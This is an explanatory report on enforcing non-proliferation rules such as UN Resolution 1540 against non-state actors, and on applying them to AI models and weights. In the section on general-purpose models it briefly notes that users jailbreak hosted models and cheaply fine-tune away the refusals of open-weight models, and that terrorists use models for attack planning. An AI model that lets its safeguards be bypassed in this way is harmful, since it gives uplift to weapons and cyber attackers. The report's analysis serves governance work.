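# Enforcing binding non-proliferation rules against non-state actors, and applying such rules to AI capabilities

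## Who the rules bind and whom they target

A non-proliferation rule is meant to stop a dangerous capability from spreading to new holders, whereas a disarmament rule makes present holders give it up. The best-known non-proliferation rules concern nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and for most of the twentieth century they focused on governments. Binding law later addressed the risk that a terrorist group, a smuggling ring or a lone individual might get such a weapon. The central text is the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, which obliges every state to keep these weapons away from non-state actors. It filled a gap in international law, according to *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance* by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group.

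A rule is binding when states have a legal duty to follow it. That duty can come from a treaty, which binds only the states that have joined, or from a Security Council decision under Chapter VII of the UN Charter (on threats to peace), which binds every UN member. According to Chatham House, a London policy institute, the Council used Chapter VII in 2004 by declaring the spread of these weapons a threat to international peace, which allowed it to set binding rules.

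The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". On a natural reading, a chemical company that keeps to its licence falls outside this definition but would fall within it if it secretly sold to a militia.

### The enforcement chain

International law places non-proliferation duties on states, but the people to be stopped are private actors. Terrorist groups are not UN members or parties to treaties, so enforcement is indirect. An international body obliges a state to act, the state binds firms and individuals through its own law, and those firms and individuals deny restricted items to the group.

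If a sect wants a chemical it could use to make nerve agent, the Security Council has no police to stop it, but it can oblige the state where the sect lives to control the chemical. That state then requires sellers to hold a licence and check their customers, and a sales clerk who finds the order suspicious refuses it. Even when the Council names a group on a sanctions list, it relies on national banks to freeze the group's assets and national border guards to stop its members.

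Such a chain can break when a state lacks the necessary laws. Resolution 1540 recognises that some states lack the "legal and regulatory infrastructure" to carry it out, and invites others to help them. Treaties had not closed this gap. The biological weapons treaty requires its parties to prohibit and prevent the acquisition of such weapons on their territory, but SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that this provision is less detailed than its counterpart in the chemical weapons treaty.

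Other states have a law but too few people to apply it. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, an account by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, covers a February 2007 Security Council debate in which South Africa, Indonesia, El Salvador, Pakistan and Peru argued that even reporting on their measures can be difficult for small states. New Zealand made a similar point about the Pacific islands. Ministries that have trouble reporting will probably also have trouble carrying out customs inspections.

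Enforcement also depends on will, because a government that sees a rule as other countries' priority has less reason to spend money on it. In the same debate, Indonesia questioned the Council's assumption of a legislative role, and Cuba objected to what it saw as deliberate ambiguity in the text. Both countries, along with Iran and South Africa, complained that non-proliferation was crowding out disarmament. But such speeches are weak evidence of what a government does at its ports, and the Council later extended the mandate of the resolution's oversight committee several times.

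Finally, a state with law, staff and goodwill may still fail to detect the transfer. This failure is the hardest to study because undetected smuggling leaves no case file. A lack of recorded cases can mean that controls work, that no group tried, or that officials missed the groups that did.

### Tools and aims

Five kinds of enforcement provision recur in these rules.

- A reporting duty is an obligation to declare laws, activities, materials or incidents to an outside body. It gives outsiders something to question, though on its own it reveals only what the reporter chose to declare.
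- An inspection is a check by outsiders, on site or by instrument, of whether a declaration is true and complete. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out such checks on nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) on chemicals.
- A sanction is a penalty, such as an asset freeze or trade ban, on a state, firm or person. It makes a violation, or help with one, more expensive.
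- A supply control is a licence, customer check or ban on the goods, services or knowledge that a capability needs. Many of these are dual-use items, with both peaceful and weapons uses, so officials usually have to sort the buyers and cannot simply stop the trade.
- A criminal prohibition makes it an offence for a person to make, hold, trade or finance the item. It lets police and courts act before an attack, provided that somebody brings them a suspect.

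IAEA and OPCW inspections start from what a state declares, but clandestine groups make no declarations. Inspections help against such groups indirectly, by showing whether the state guards its own stocks. Writers on AI tend to turn to inspections first. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for international control of the processing power behind AI, treats the IAEA and the OPCW as the strongest precedents because they combine legal obligations with technical verification.

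The tools also serve different aims, which are easily confused. Denial is meant to keep the capability from the group. Deterrence threatens consequences if the group uses a capability it may have. Punishing helpers targets the supplier, banker, broker or government whose help the group needed.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for managing the national security risks of advanced AI, argues for denial, meaning that states must limit what rogue actors are able to do, because such actors are less predictable. This is persuasive for groups that have no territory to lose and whose members are ready to die, but less so for criminals who want money and want to avoid prison. Those who help them are easier to threaten than either, since most have an address, a bank account and a business licence. The proposal also credits the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with uniting powers to keep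 fissile material from terrorists. This seems to overstate the treaty's role, since it is mainly about which states may have nuclear weapons, and the UN Security Council needed a separate resolution to deal with private actors.

### General-purpose models and their weights

A general-purpose AI model is a trained system that can do many kinds of tasks. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of an assessment guided by more than 100 independent experts, contrasts such models with systems limited to a single function. The same general-purpose model may draft a letter, correct a program and explain a chemistry paper. It is an extreme case of a dual-use item, because the ability that helps a microbiology student may be much the same one that helps a poisoner.

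A language model's weights are a very long list of numbers that hold what it has learned. The model turns a user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through a long series of arithmetical steps, and produces a likely continuation. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the continuations are good. This takes a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train or run a model, but the resulting weights can be stored in a file. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model and alter it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples.

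With a hosted model, users never receive that file. They send requests to the operator's servers and get answers back, so the operator can log a request, refuse it or close the account. Users can sometimes get past refusals with clever phrasing, which is called jailbreaking, but the operator still has a chance to notice and respond.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer this term to "open-source" because many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or the full code. Researchers can study and adapt an open-weight model without asking permission, but users can also remove its built-in refusals by fine-tuning, at little cost. A developer can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that such terms have much effect, and point to allegations that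 Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, another summary of the 2026 safety assessment, adds that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace.

Whether a model is hosted or open-weight makes a large difference to the enforcement chain. The operator of a hosted model, much like a chemical seller, can check its customers and turn them away. A developer who publishes weights has no customer list to check. A hosted model can also become open-weight if its operator changes policy or if someone steals and publishes the weights, and there is no reliable way to reverse this.

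The discussion of dangerous capabilities mostly concerns help with biological and chemical weapons and help with cyberattacks. Governments and companies named both in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The evidence that models can help an attacker is more concrete for cyberattacks. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* describes AI systems that write harmful code and find exploitable flaws in software, an AI agent that placed in the top 5% of teams in a major security competition in 2025, and underground markets where criminals buy ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill they need.

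In 2025, Özcan and colleagues reported a broad consensus that future models would very likely give significant help to motivated users of average expertise, including with the creation of novel pathogens. *AI-enabled terrorism* (2026), an account of an event that the research organisation FAR.AI held in New York in September 2026, reports that terrorists increasingly use language models to scale up weapons development and attack planning. This use alone does not establish how much the models added, since a group may learn from a model only what it could have found in a library.

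The two dangers also give enforcers different opportunities to intervene. Someone with an excellent recipe for a pathogen or nerve agent still needs materials, equipment and a place to work, and the older supply controls apply to those. Someone breaking into a hospital's network needs little besides a computer and a connection, so if a model supplies the missing skill, customs officers have almost nothing left to block.

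### Scarce material and copyable files

A nuclear explosive needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Few states can produce these fissile materials, because production takes enrichment plants or reactors that are expensive and hard to hide. A plant's operator can weigh the stock and later check it against the recorded weight, so a theft shows up as a shortfall. If police recover the stolen material, the thief no longer has it, and material used in a bomb cannot be used again. Resolution 1540 requires states to "account for and secure" dangerous items, which presupposes that the items can be accounted for and secured, as fissile material can.

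A weights file has almost none of these properties. A copy is as good as the original and costs almost nothing to make. Stealing a copy leaves the original in place, so the owner may not know about the theft. The file does not wear out with use, and no authority could be sure it had found every copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks as spreading internationally and irreversibly once a developer releases the weights. Its agenda includes tools for tracing harmful models already in circulation, on the reasoning that prevention alone will not be enough.

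A single failure has more lasting consequences with model weights than with plutonium. If a state lets a kilogram of plutonium slip, that is a disaster, but the next group still has to find its own kilogram, and better security can still protect the rest. Once a state or firm lets a weights file get out, better security can no longer contain that model. Enforcement therefore has to come before the release or theft, or target something other than the file.

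The contrast between weapons materials and AI can be overstated. Someone who steals a vial of a pathogen can grow more of it, and weapon designs could be copied long before language models existed. Running a large model at scale still takes advanced chips, which are physical objects that officials can count and sellers can refuse to ship. This makes chips a possible chokepoint, meaning a step that almost every route to a capability must pass through and that few suppliers control. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore recommends that states secure the chips as well as the weights.

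AI and nuclear material also differ in who holds them to begin with. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, lists the prominent role of non-state actors among the reasons why nuclear institutions may be a poor model for AI. These actors include the companies that build AI systems. A rule on AI would depend on private firms, the middle of the chain, far more than a rule on plutonium does. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a study of AI and international law, observes that international organisations are often ill-suited to the direct participation of such firms and often vehemently oppose it.

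### The law as of December 2026

As of December 2026, there appears to be no binding international rule on the spread of AI capabilities to non-state actors. Resolution 1540 might cover a person who used a model to help a group build a biological weapon, but it has no provision on models themselves. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention requires its parties to punish hacking and the trade in programs designed mainly for hacking, but a general-purpose model does not easily fit that description. The Council's 2024 AI convention is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

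The Security Council has repeatedly discussed AI without legislating. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records meetings in July 2023, December 2024 and April 2025, all without a vote. The General Assembly's AI resolution of March 2024 is non-binding, as *Silicon Sovereigns* notes. At another Council meeting in September 2026, the United States rejected international AI controls while China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Either country could veto a Chapter VII resolution, so an AI counterpart to Resolution 1540 looks unattainable for now.

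Diplomacy on AI in November 2026 produced no treaty. On the 9th, nine heads of state or government and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris declaration. It is the most relevant agreement to non-state actors because the developers acknowledged the risk that users will strip the safeguards from models. But its commitments are political, and neither the United States nor China signed. Later that month, the two countries' presidents reached an understanding about human involvement in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That understanding does not address who may obtain a model. Their governments had agreed in September to set up a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points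 out that these have no enforcement or verification mechanisms.

On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed a summit in Barbados by urging states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (dpa-AFX) quotes him as saying that states should "begin discussions".

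Part of the reluctance comes from states that have no frontier models to protect. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation took part in negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, a UN framework for digital cooperation. She told Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that developing countries asked whether talk of AI safety was a way to deny them the technology, and that some suspected another arrangement like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Dwan sees more agreement on safety now. But a rule against the spread of AI would depend on those same governments to pass laws and monitor their borders.

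## What the legal texts require of states

Only some of the twelve numbered paragraphs in Resolution 1540 are binding. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, Ahlström's legal commentary in the 2007 SIPRI yearbook, explains that states must carry out what the Security Council "decides", while what it "calls upon" or "invites" them to do is only a recommendation. Paragraphs 1 to 5 contain decisions. The first three place duties on states, the fourth sets up a committee and the fifth protects the existing weapons treaties. Most of the rest, including the passages on control lists and on stopping smugglers in transit, consists of recommendations.

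### The duties in paragraphs 1 to 3

Under paragraph 1, states may not give "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to make, acquire, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Ahlström reads this as covering money, dual-use goods and finished weapons at every stage of a group's effort. The paragraph fits governments that sponsor such a group. Paragraphs 2 and 3 matter more when a government merely fails to notice one, because that is not obviously support.

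Paragraph 2 requires every state to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from making, possessing, transporting or using these weapons. The laws must also cover anyone who attempts, assists or finances these acts, or takes part in them as an accomplice. Attempt and complicity are ideas from criminal law, although the paragraph does not use the word "criminal", and the committee has looked for laws that punish as well as prohibit. In a 2006 review that Ahlström summarises, it found two kinds of law insufficient. Some states had pointed to their export laws, which do not cover a person who makes a nerve agent at home and never exports it. Others had passed laws against terrorists acquiring such weapons, which can miss people motivated by profit.

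Paragraph 3 deals with the weapons and with "related materials", and asks for the most work:

- Under 3(a), states must account for the items and secure them in production, use, storage and transport.
- Under 3(b), they must protect them physically, which in practice means guards, locks and alarms.
- Under 3(c), they need border controls and police work against illicit trafficking and brokering. A broker arranges a sale between other people and may never touch the goods.
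- Under 3(d), they must control exports, transit, re-export and trans-shipment (moving cargo from one ship or aircraft to another on the way). They must also control the financing and transport of such trade, check end users, and set criminal or civil penalties.

*Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Chatham House's briefing on the resolution (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, 2004), points out that paragraph 3 is not limited to non-state actors, so a state has to control these items whoever holds them. The committee insisted in 2006 that the requirement binds all states, including those that own no such items, because smugglers can route goods through a country that has no controls.

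How far paragraph 3 reaches depends on the footnote that defines "related materials". The term includes materials, equipment and technology that "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" cover or that appear on national control lists, if they could help someone develop, make or use the weapons. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, traces the words "equipment and technology" to a change that the drafters made within three days in December 2003. The footnote defines "means of delivery" much more narrowly, as only missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems specially designed to deliver such weapons. This excludes a piloted crop-duster, but the resolution still covers a chemical or biological agent in its tank.

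### The committee and its reports

The committee consists of all fifteen Council members. The Council gave it a two-year mandate in 2004 and has since extended it to 30 November 2032, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2663*. Paragraph 4 "calls upon" states to send the committee a first report within six months on the steps they have taken or intend to take. The best-known reporting duty in this field is therefore strictly a request, though UN Press counted 185 states that had complied by 2025.

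Staff transfer the reports into a matrix, a table with a row for each requirement. *All About Operative Paragraph 3 (c) and (d)*, a guide from the UN's crime and justice research institute (UNICRI), lists the rows on trade, which include licensing, brokering, transit, re-export, finance and end-user controls. The matrix makes gaps easy to see, but an entry usually means that a law exists, which doesn't show that customs officers have ever enforced it.

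A small group of experts helps the committee but has little independence. According to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, the group has no agreed mandate to approach a state unprompted. It also cannot advise a state directly on which of its duties to tackle first. Its proposals need the committee's approval under a no-objection procedure, so one member can block them. In November 2025, the United States complained that one Council member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings, while Russia objected to attempts to expand their work beyond the mandate (Security Council Report, 2026).

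Guidance has also come slowly. The Council asked the committee in 2011 to consider a technical reference guide for states. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), reports that the committee has now published its first, a voluntary guide on national export controls.

### What the resolution leaves out

The resolution contains no common control list. Paragraph 6 "recognizes the utility" of national lists and encourages states to develop them, but the text does not name any chemical, pathogen or machine. A shared list was possible, since groups of supplier states already kept detailed ones, but Pakistan told the Council in 2004 that lists from such "closed regimes" could not automatically apply to states outside them. As a result, Ahlström observes, the resolution identifies neither the "arrangements" it refers to nor whose national list counts.

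So if a government put the weights of a model with strong biological capabilities on its national control list, the definition of related materials would arguably cover them, at least in that country. It is unclear whether any other state would then have to control the same weights, and Pakistan's objection suggests that many would refuse.

The resolution also provides for no inspections, and the committee has no right to enter a port, laboratory or ministry. States can ask for a peer review, and Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan held a joint one in 2017, but the Stimson Center notes that such reviews are less frequent than peer reviews in nuclear security.

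The resolution also sets no sanction for states that do nothing. Several governments had feared that invoking Chapter VII would authorize force against states that were slow to comply. Britain assured them that any enforcement action "would require a new Council decision", and Germany said the same. Drafts from December 2003 had called on states to "interdict" suspect shipments if necessary. Datan writes that China was the last permanent member to accept the text, and did so only after the word "interdict" was removed. Paragraph 10 now recommends "cooperative action" consistent with international law, which gives a navy no new right to board a foreign ship on the high seas. When dozens of states had still not reported by 2006, the Council adopted another binding resolution, but Ahlström notes that its binding parts were addressed to the committee, not to the states that had failed to report.

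Paragraphs 2 and 3 repeatedly use the phrase "appropriate effective", or a close variant, but the resolution gives no test for either word. A state can therefore decide for itself whether a small fine for unlicensed exports is an appropriate penalty, or whether two inspectors make a border control effective. Lawyers often use the negotiating record to interpret vague wording, but none has been published for this resolution. The committee therefore has much less basis for saying that a state's law is inadequate than for saying that the state has left a row of the matrix blank.

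States probably would not have agreed to the text without some of this vagueness. According to the Pakistan Mission to the UN's *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the sponsors had given assurances that they did not seek to prescribe specific legislation. The Stimson Center adds that states have since come closer to a shared understanding by exchanging model laws. Vague wording also lets states adapt the rules to their circumstances, since a country with one small port does not need a customs service like that of the Netherlands. But it also allows two states to claim full compliance when one is far easier to smuggle through than the other.

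### Nuclear safeguards

The treaties that paragraph 5 protects have stronger mechanisms. Each state that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. The standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, aims for "timely detection" of any diversion of "significant quantities" of that material. Both terms have numerical definitions.

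A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. Whether detection is timely depends on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA usually aims to detect diversion within about one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for such material in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

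The basic method is bookkeeping, known as material accountancy. For each part of a plant, the operator calculates:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a store opens the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg, ships 50 kg and then measures 127 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. The shortfall may be due to theft or measurement error, since weighing and chemical analysis are never exact. If the combined errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and inspectors raise an alarm whenever the shortfall exceeds 1.645σ, false alarms will occur 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of catching a loss of 8 kg, the inspectors need 8 kg to be at least 2.93σ, so σ can be no more than about 2.7 kg.

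A small store may manage that. A reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an error of 1% has a σ of 80 kg. A loss of 8 kg there would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, barely more often than if nothing were missing. The IAEA therefore supplements the annual balance at such plants with seals, cameras and more frequent measurements.

The Additional Protocol was a response to inspectors' discovery, after the 1991 Gulf War, that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its safeguarded sites. The IAEA approved the model text in 1997. A state that brings it into force must declare much more, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can ask to see any building on a nuclear site, usually at 24 hours' notice, and can take swabs that reveal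 minute traces of uranium or plutonium. States may decline the protocol, and some with significant nuclear activities have.

IAEA safeguards were designed to catch a government that cheats. They help against theft mainly because they oblige the state to run a national accounting system, so that someone will notice if material goes missing. They are weaker against a patient insider who takes a few hundred grams at a time, and they do not cover the radioactive sources in hospitals and factories that could be used in a dirty bomb. Safeguards inspectors also do not assess guards and fences. A separate convention covers physical protection, and the IAEA sends advisers when a state invites them.

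### The chemical and biological treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and has it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Three lists, called schedules, determine how closely the OPCW monitors particular chemicals.

Schedule 1 lists agents such as sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no peaceful use. A state may keep no more than one tonne of them in total, for research, medical or protective work. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make mustard gas but also inks and dyes. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War weapon now used to make plastics. States must declare plants that handle more than a set amount a year, and OPCW inspectors check the declarations. The thresholds for declaration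 and routine inspection are one and ten tonnes for thiodiglycol, and 30 and 200 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals.

Those thresholds suit a search for a military programme. A group planning to attack a train station would need only kilograms, far less than any amount a plant has to declare.

The convention also allows challenge inspections, in which one party demands that the OPCW inspect any place on another party's territory. The challenged state cannot refuse, though it may shroud equipment unrelated to the complaint. No state is on record as having used the procedure. Inspectors could in principle search a rented farmhouse, but the accusing state would have to know which one, the host state gets advance warning, and several days can pass before inspectors get inside. Local police who knew the address could get there the same day.

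Article VII of the convention bears most directly on private actors. It obliges each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything that the convention forbids to states, to back this with criminal penalties, and to apply those penalties to its own nationals abroad. Parties must also tell the OPCW what measures they have taken. These obligations had a visible effect by the 2006 review, in which the committee found laws on chemical weapons the most promising of the three fields. Ahlström credits much of this to an OPCW programme that pressed states to pass the legislation.

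Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires states to legislate, but the convention has no organisation to press them to do so. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks collapsed. Parties are meant to exchange yearly forms about their laboratories and outbreaks, but many do not fill them in and nobody verifies them. A party that suspects another of a breach can complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation. In December 2022 the parties set up a working group whose subjects include compliance and verification, but as of late 2026 the convention still appears to have no inspectors.

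Inspections of pathogen stocks would be hard to design even if states cooperated willingly. Inspectors can check for missing plutonium by subtracting the amount they measure from the amount on record, but this method doesn't work for pathogens because a thief can regrow one from a tiny sample.

### Freezing the money

Two older resolutions target a group's funds. Resolution 1267 (1999) began as a measure against the Taliban and became the basis for a UN list of people and organisations linked to al-Qaida and, later, Islamic State. A government proposes a name, and a committee of Council members approves it by consensus. Every state must then freeze the listed party's assets without delay, bar it from travelling and stop arms sales to it. Banks carry out the freeze by comparing customers and payments with the list and blocking any match.

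Resolution 1373 (2001), which the Council adopted soon after the attacks of 11 September, requires states to freeze the assets of anyone who commits or supports terrorist acts. There is no UN list of such people under the resolution, so each state decides who they are. A government can therefore act against a local group that the Council has never discussed, but states may also disagree about whether the same account holder is a terrorist.

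Both tools depend on identifying a person first. An unlisted group passes the bank's check, and so does a listed person who uses a cousin's company. People can also be listed wrongly, and for years those on the Security Council's 1267 list had no independent body to hear their complaints. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU measure freezing the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because he had not been able to defend himself. The Security Council created an ombudsperson for such cases in 2009.

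### How a voluntary list becomes law

The supplier groups' lists contain most of the detail missing from Resolution 1540. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological ones, the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use technology. These groups consist of exporting governments and are not based on a treaty. Members agree on entries by consensus, and an entry has no legal force until a government copies it into its own law. The EU does this through one regulation with a long annex, and the United States through its Commerce Control List. States outside the groups may copy the lists too, and UNICRI's guide suggests them as a source.

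Once an item is on a national list, exporting it without a licence is an offence. The manufacturer checks the product against the list and applies for a licence, naming the buyer and the use. Officials look into the buyer, sometimes by sending embassy staff to the address, and may ask for a signed promise not to resell. Customs can stop a shipment that has no licence.

Catch-all controls cover unlisted items because buyers could otherwise choose goods just below a control list's thresholds. Under EU law, an exporter of an unlisted item needs a licence if the authorities have told it that the item may be meant for weapons of mass destruction. If the exporter itself knows of such a use, it must inform the authorities and wait for their decision. American rules define knowledge more broadly, to include awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the controls by deliberately not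 asking. Warning signs include a customer who does not know what the machine does or who declines installation and training.

Licensing can also apply when nothing physically crosses a border, as when an engineer emails a drawing. UNICRI's guide treats these intangible transfers as part of the export-control duty and refers readers to an article on artificial intelligence for the difficulties they raise. One difficulty is that American and EU rules generally exempt information that is already public. The operator of a hosted model could in principle need a licence to send the model's weights abroad, but the exemption would cover most weights that anyone can already download.

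### One order through three countries

Suppose a sect in one country wants to make a nerve agent and needs a corrosion-resistant reaction vessel from a manufacturer in another. The sect's treasurer sets up a company in a trading hub between the two, which has a free-trade zone, and the company claims to supply dye makers.

1. The treasurer registers the company in the hub. If the purpose is to obtain a weapon, paragraph 2 requires the hub to have made this an offence, as an attempt or as assistance. The registry clerk sees an ordinary form.
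2. The company orders a 300-litre glass-lined vessel. The Australia Group lists such vessels above 100 litres, so if the manufacturer's country has adopted the list, the sale needs a licence and an end-user check under paragraph 3(d). Had the treasurer ordered four vessels of 90 litres, only a catch-all control would apply, and only if somebody became suspicious.
3. The company pays through a bank in the hub. Resolutions 1267 and 1373 require a freeze if the sect or the treasurer is on a list, and paragraph 3(d) requires controls on financing. The name on the transfer is that of a new dye supplier.
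4. The vessel arrives in the free-trade zone and leaves again with new papers. The controls on trans-shipment and re-export in paragraph 3(d) apply. If the company only arranges the deal and the vessel goes straight to the sect's country, the relevant duty is the one on brokering in paragraph 3(c).
5. Customs officers in the sect's country see a vessel for making dyes. Paragraph 3(c) requires them to be able to detect illicit trafficking.
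6. The sect starts production. This is a crime under the laws that paragraph 2 and Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention require, and it is now a matter for the police.

The licence application is the best chance to stop the order, because it is the only step where an official must ask who wants the vessel and why before it leaves the factory. Every later check starts from papers that the group wrote. If the hub has no re-export control, officials in the manufacturer's country may be the only ones who ever ask. The committee could record the missing control in its matrix, but that would not automatically lead to further action.

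Prosecution also raises the question of which country's courts may try the treasurer. Gibson and Shirazyan (2012), in *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, set out the bases on which a state can apply its law. The strongest is territory, which covers even a crime that only began or ended in the country. The next is nationality, which allows a state to punish its own citizens for what they do abroad. Claims based on harm to a state's citizens, effects on its national security, or the gravity of the crime alone are more contested. The hub's courts can readily try the treasurer, as can those of the treasurer's home country if its law extends abroad. Only 51 of the 179 states in the study reported extending their law in this way. The manufacturer's country can prosecute a complicit sales manager but may need another state to extradite the treasurer.

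### Whether the Council may legislate

The fifteen governments on the Security Council wrote these rules for what were then 191 UN members. Marschik (2005) explains in *The Security Council as World Legislator* that the Council had acted on particular conflicts before 2001. Resolution 1373 was the first to create general and abstract duties with no end date tied to a crisis, and Resolution 1540 did the same. India supported the aim, but Nambiar (2004) complained in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* that the Council was assuming "legislative and treaty-making powers" that the UN Charter does not give it. India added that it would not accept outside standards on matters for its own parliament if they conflicted with its constitution or national interests.

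Other governments made similar points in the open debate of 22 April 2004, recorded in the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004). Algeria said that the Charter clearly contains no mandate to legislate, but accepted that the Council had to act because no binding standard existed and the threat was urgent. The Philippines called the text "an exceptional measure" and asked that those it would bind be heard. Brazil worried about the independence of national congresses, which would be under an international order to pass laws. All three were Council members and voted for the resolution six days later.

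Ahlström's legal reply rests on the Charter's wording. Article 39 lets the Council determine that a threat to the peace exists, without saying that the threat must be a specific situation. Article 41 lists measures short of force only as examples, and the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal relied on this when it upheld its own creation by the Council. The Charter gives the Council only an advisory role on how states arm themselves in general, which is harder for defenders to answer. Resolution 1540 mostly avoids this problem, since it requires states to control private actors and materials and does not limit any state's lawful arsenal.

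The practical defence of lawmaking by the Security Council is its speed. *The Security Council as World Legislator* (Chesterman, 2006) reports that the lawyer Thomas Franck, speaking on a panel, contrasted the twelve years that states took to negotiate the law of the sea with how quickly the Council can act. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst add that more than 30 states outside the Council spoke in the open debate, which was unusual. They also concede that few amendments followed and that the real bargaining took place in private, at first between the United States and Britain alone.

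The legal case for the resolution seems the better one, and no government is likely to get a court to strike it down. But the objection has practical force. Chesterman observes that the Council's small size helps it act quickly as a police officer but is a weakness when it legislates, because it has to rely on other states to pass the laws and pay the inspectors. Franck proposed that the Council bind itself to consult regional groups before adopting general rules. *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council* (Wang, 2025) denies that the Council has a legislative power but accepts that these resolutions bind. It finds that the Council, having learned from Resolution 1540, has largely avoided adopting more of them in the past decade.

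## What theory predicts about enforcement

The Security Council can oblige states to pass laws against private proliferators, but those laws stop only people who expect to lose by breaking them and people whom officials physically prevent from doing so. Simple arithmetic shows whom penalties can deter and how much the rules must rely on blocking access to the item.

### When a penalty deters

Suppose a violation brings a gain b if nobody detects it, and a loss F if the authorities detect it in time to stop it. If p is the chance of detection, the violator can expect on average:

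(1 − p) × b − p × F

Someone who cares only about this average will stay out when it is below zero, which happens when:

p > b / (b + F)

For a broker with b = 1 and F = 9, the threshold is 10%, so the trade becomes unprofitable if officials catch slightly more than one such deal in ten. A fine risk of only about 1% would deter a bank that would earn $20,000 from a suspicious client and face a $2 million fine.

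If a group's members expect to die in the attack, however, their F is close to zero, so the required chance of detection approaches 100%. Even with F = 0.1, it is 91%, which would be hard for any customs service to achieve. Penalties therefore mainly deter the suppliers, brokers, banks and governments whose help the group needs.

Detection still matters for people whom no penalty deters, because a 90% detection rate stops nine attempts in ten even if it discourages none. People may also be deterred by the time and resources an attempt uses, including months they could have spent on ordinary explosives. If they lose c whether or not the attempt succeeds, the chance of detection needed to deter them falls to (b − c) / (b + F). With b = 1, F = 0 and c = 0.4, a 60% chance is enough. Supply controls raise c, so they can discourage even people who are indifferent to prison, while an AI model that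 saves a group months of work lowers it.

The formula assumes that people know p. A sales manager who has never heard of a prosecution may act as if the risk were zero, whatever the true rate is.

### One opening among 190 states

A group that fails to buy an item in one country can try another. If each of 190 states independently has a 1% chance of letting the item through, the chance that at least one does is about 85% (1 − 0.99^190).

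Improving states' average performance has a limited effect. If every state halved its failure rate, the chance of an opening somewhere would still be 61%. Reducing that chance to 10% would require each state to fail no more than about once in 1,800 cases.

The 85% is the chance that an opening exists. The smuggler still has to find it, and each failed attempt may lead to an arrest. For a physical item, the opening also yields only one shipment. Model weights spread by copying, so the relevant figure is the chance of even one failure, which grows with the number of holders. If developers in five countries hold a file and each country has the same 1% chance of losing it, the chance of a leak is about 5%. With holders in 50 countries, it is about 40%.

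The independence assumption is doubtful. Many states use the same control lists and exchange warnings about buyers, and a forged certificate that gets past one licensing office may get past others. If all 190 states succeeded or failed together, the chance of an opening would be 1%. If failures tended to cluster but did not always coincide, the chance would be between 1% and 85%.

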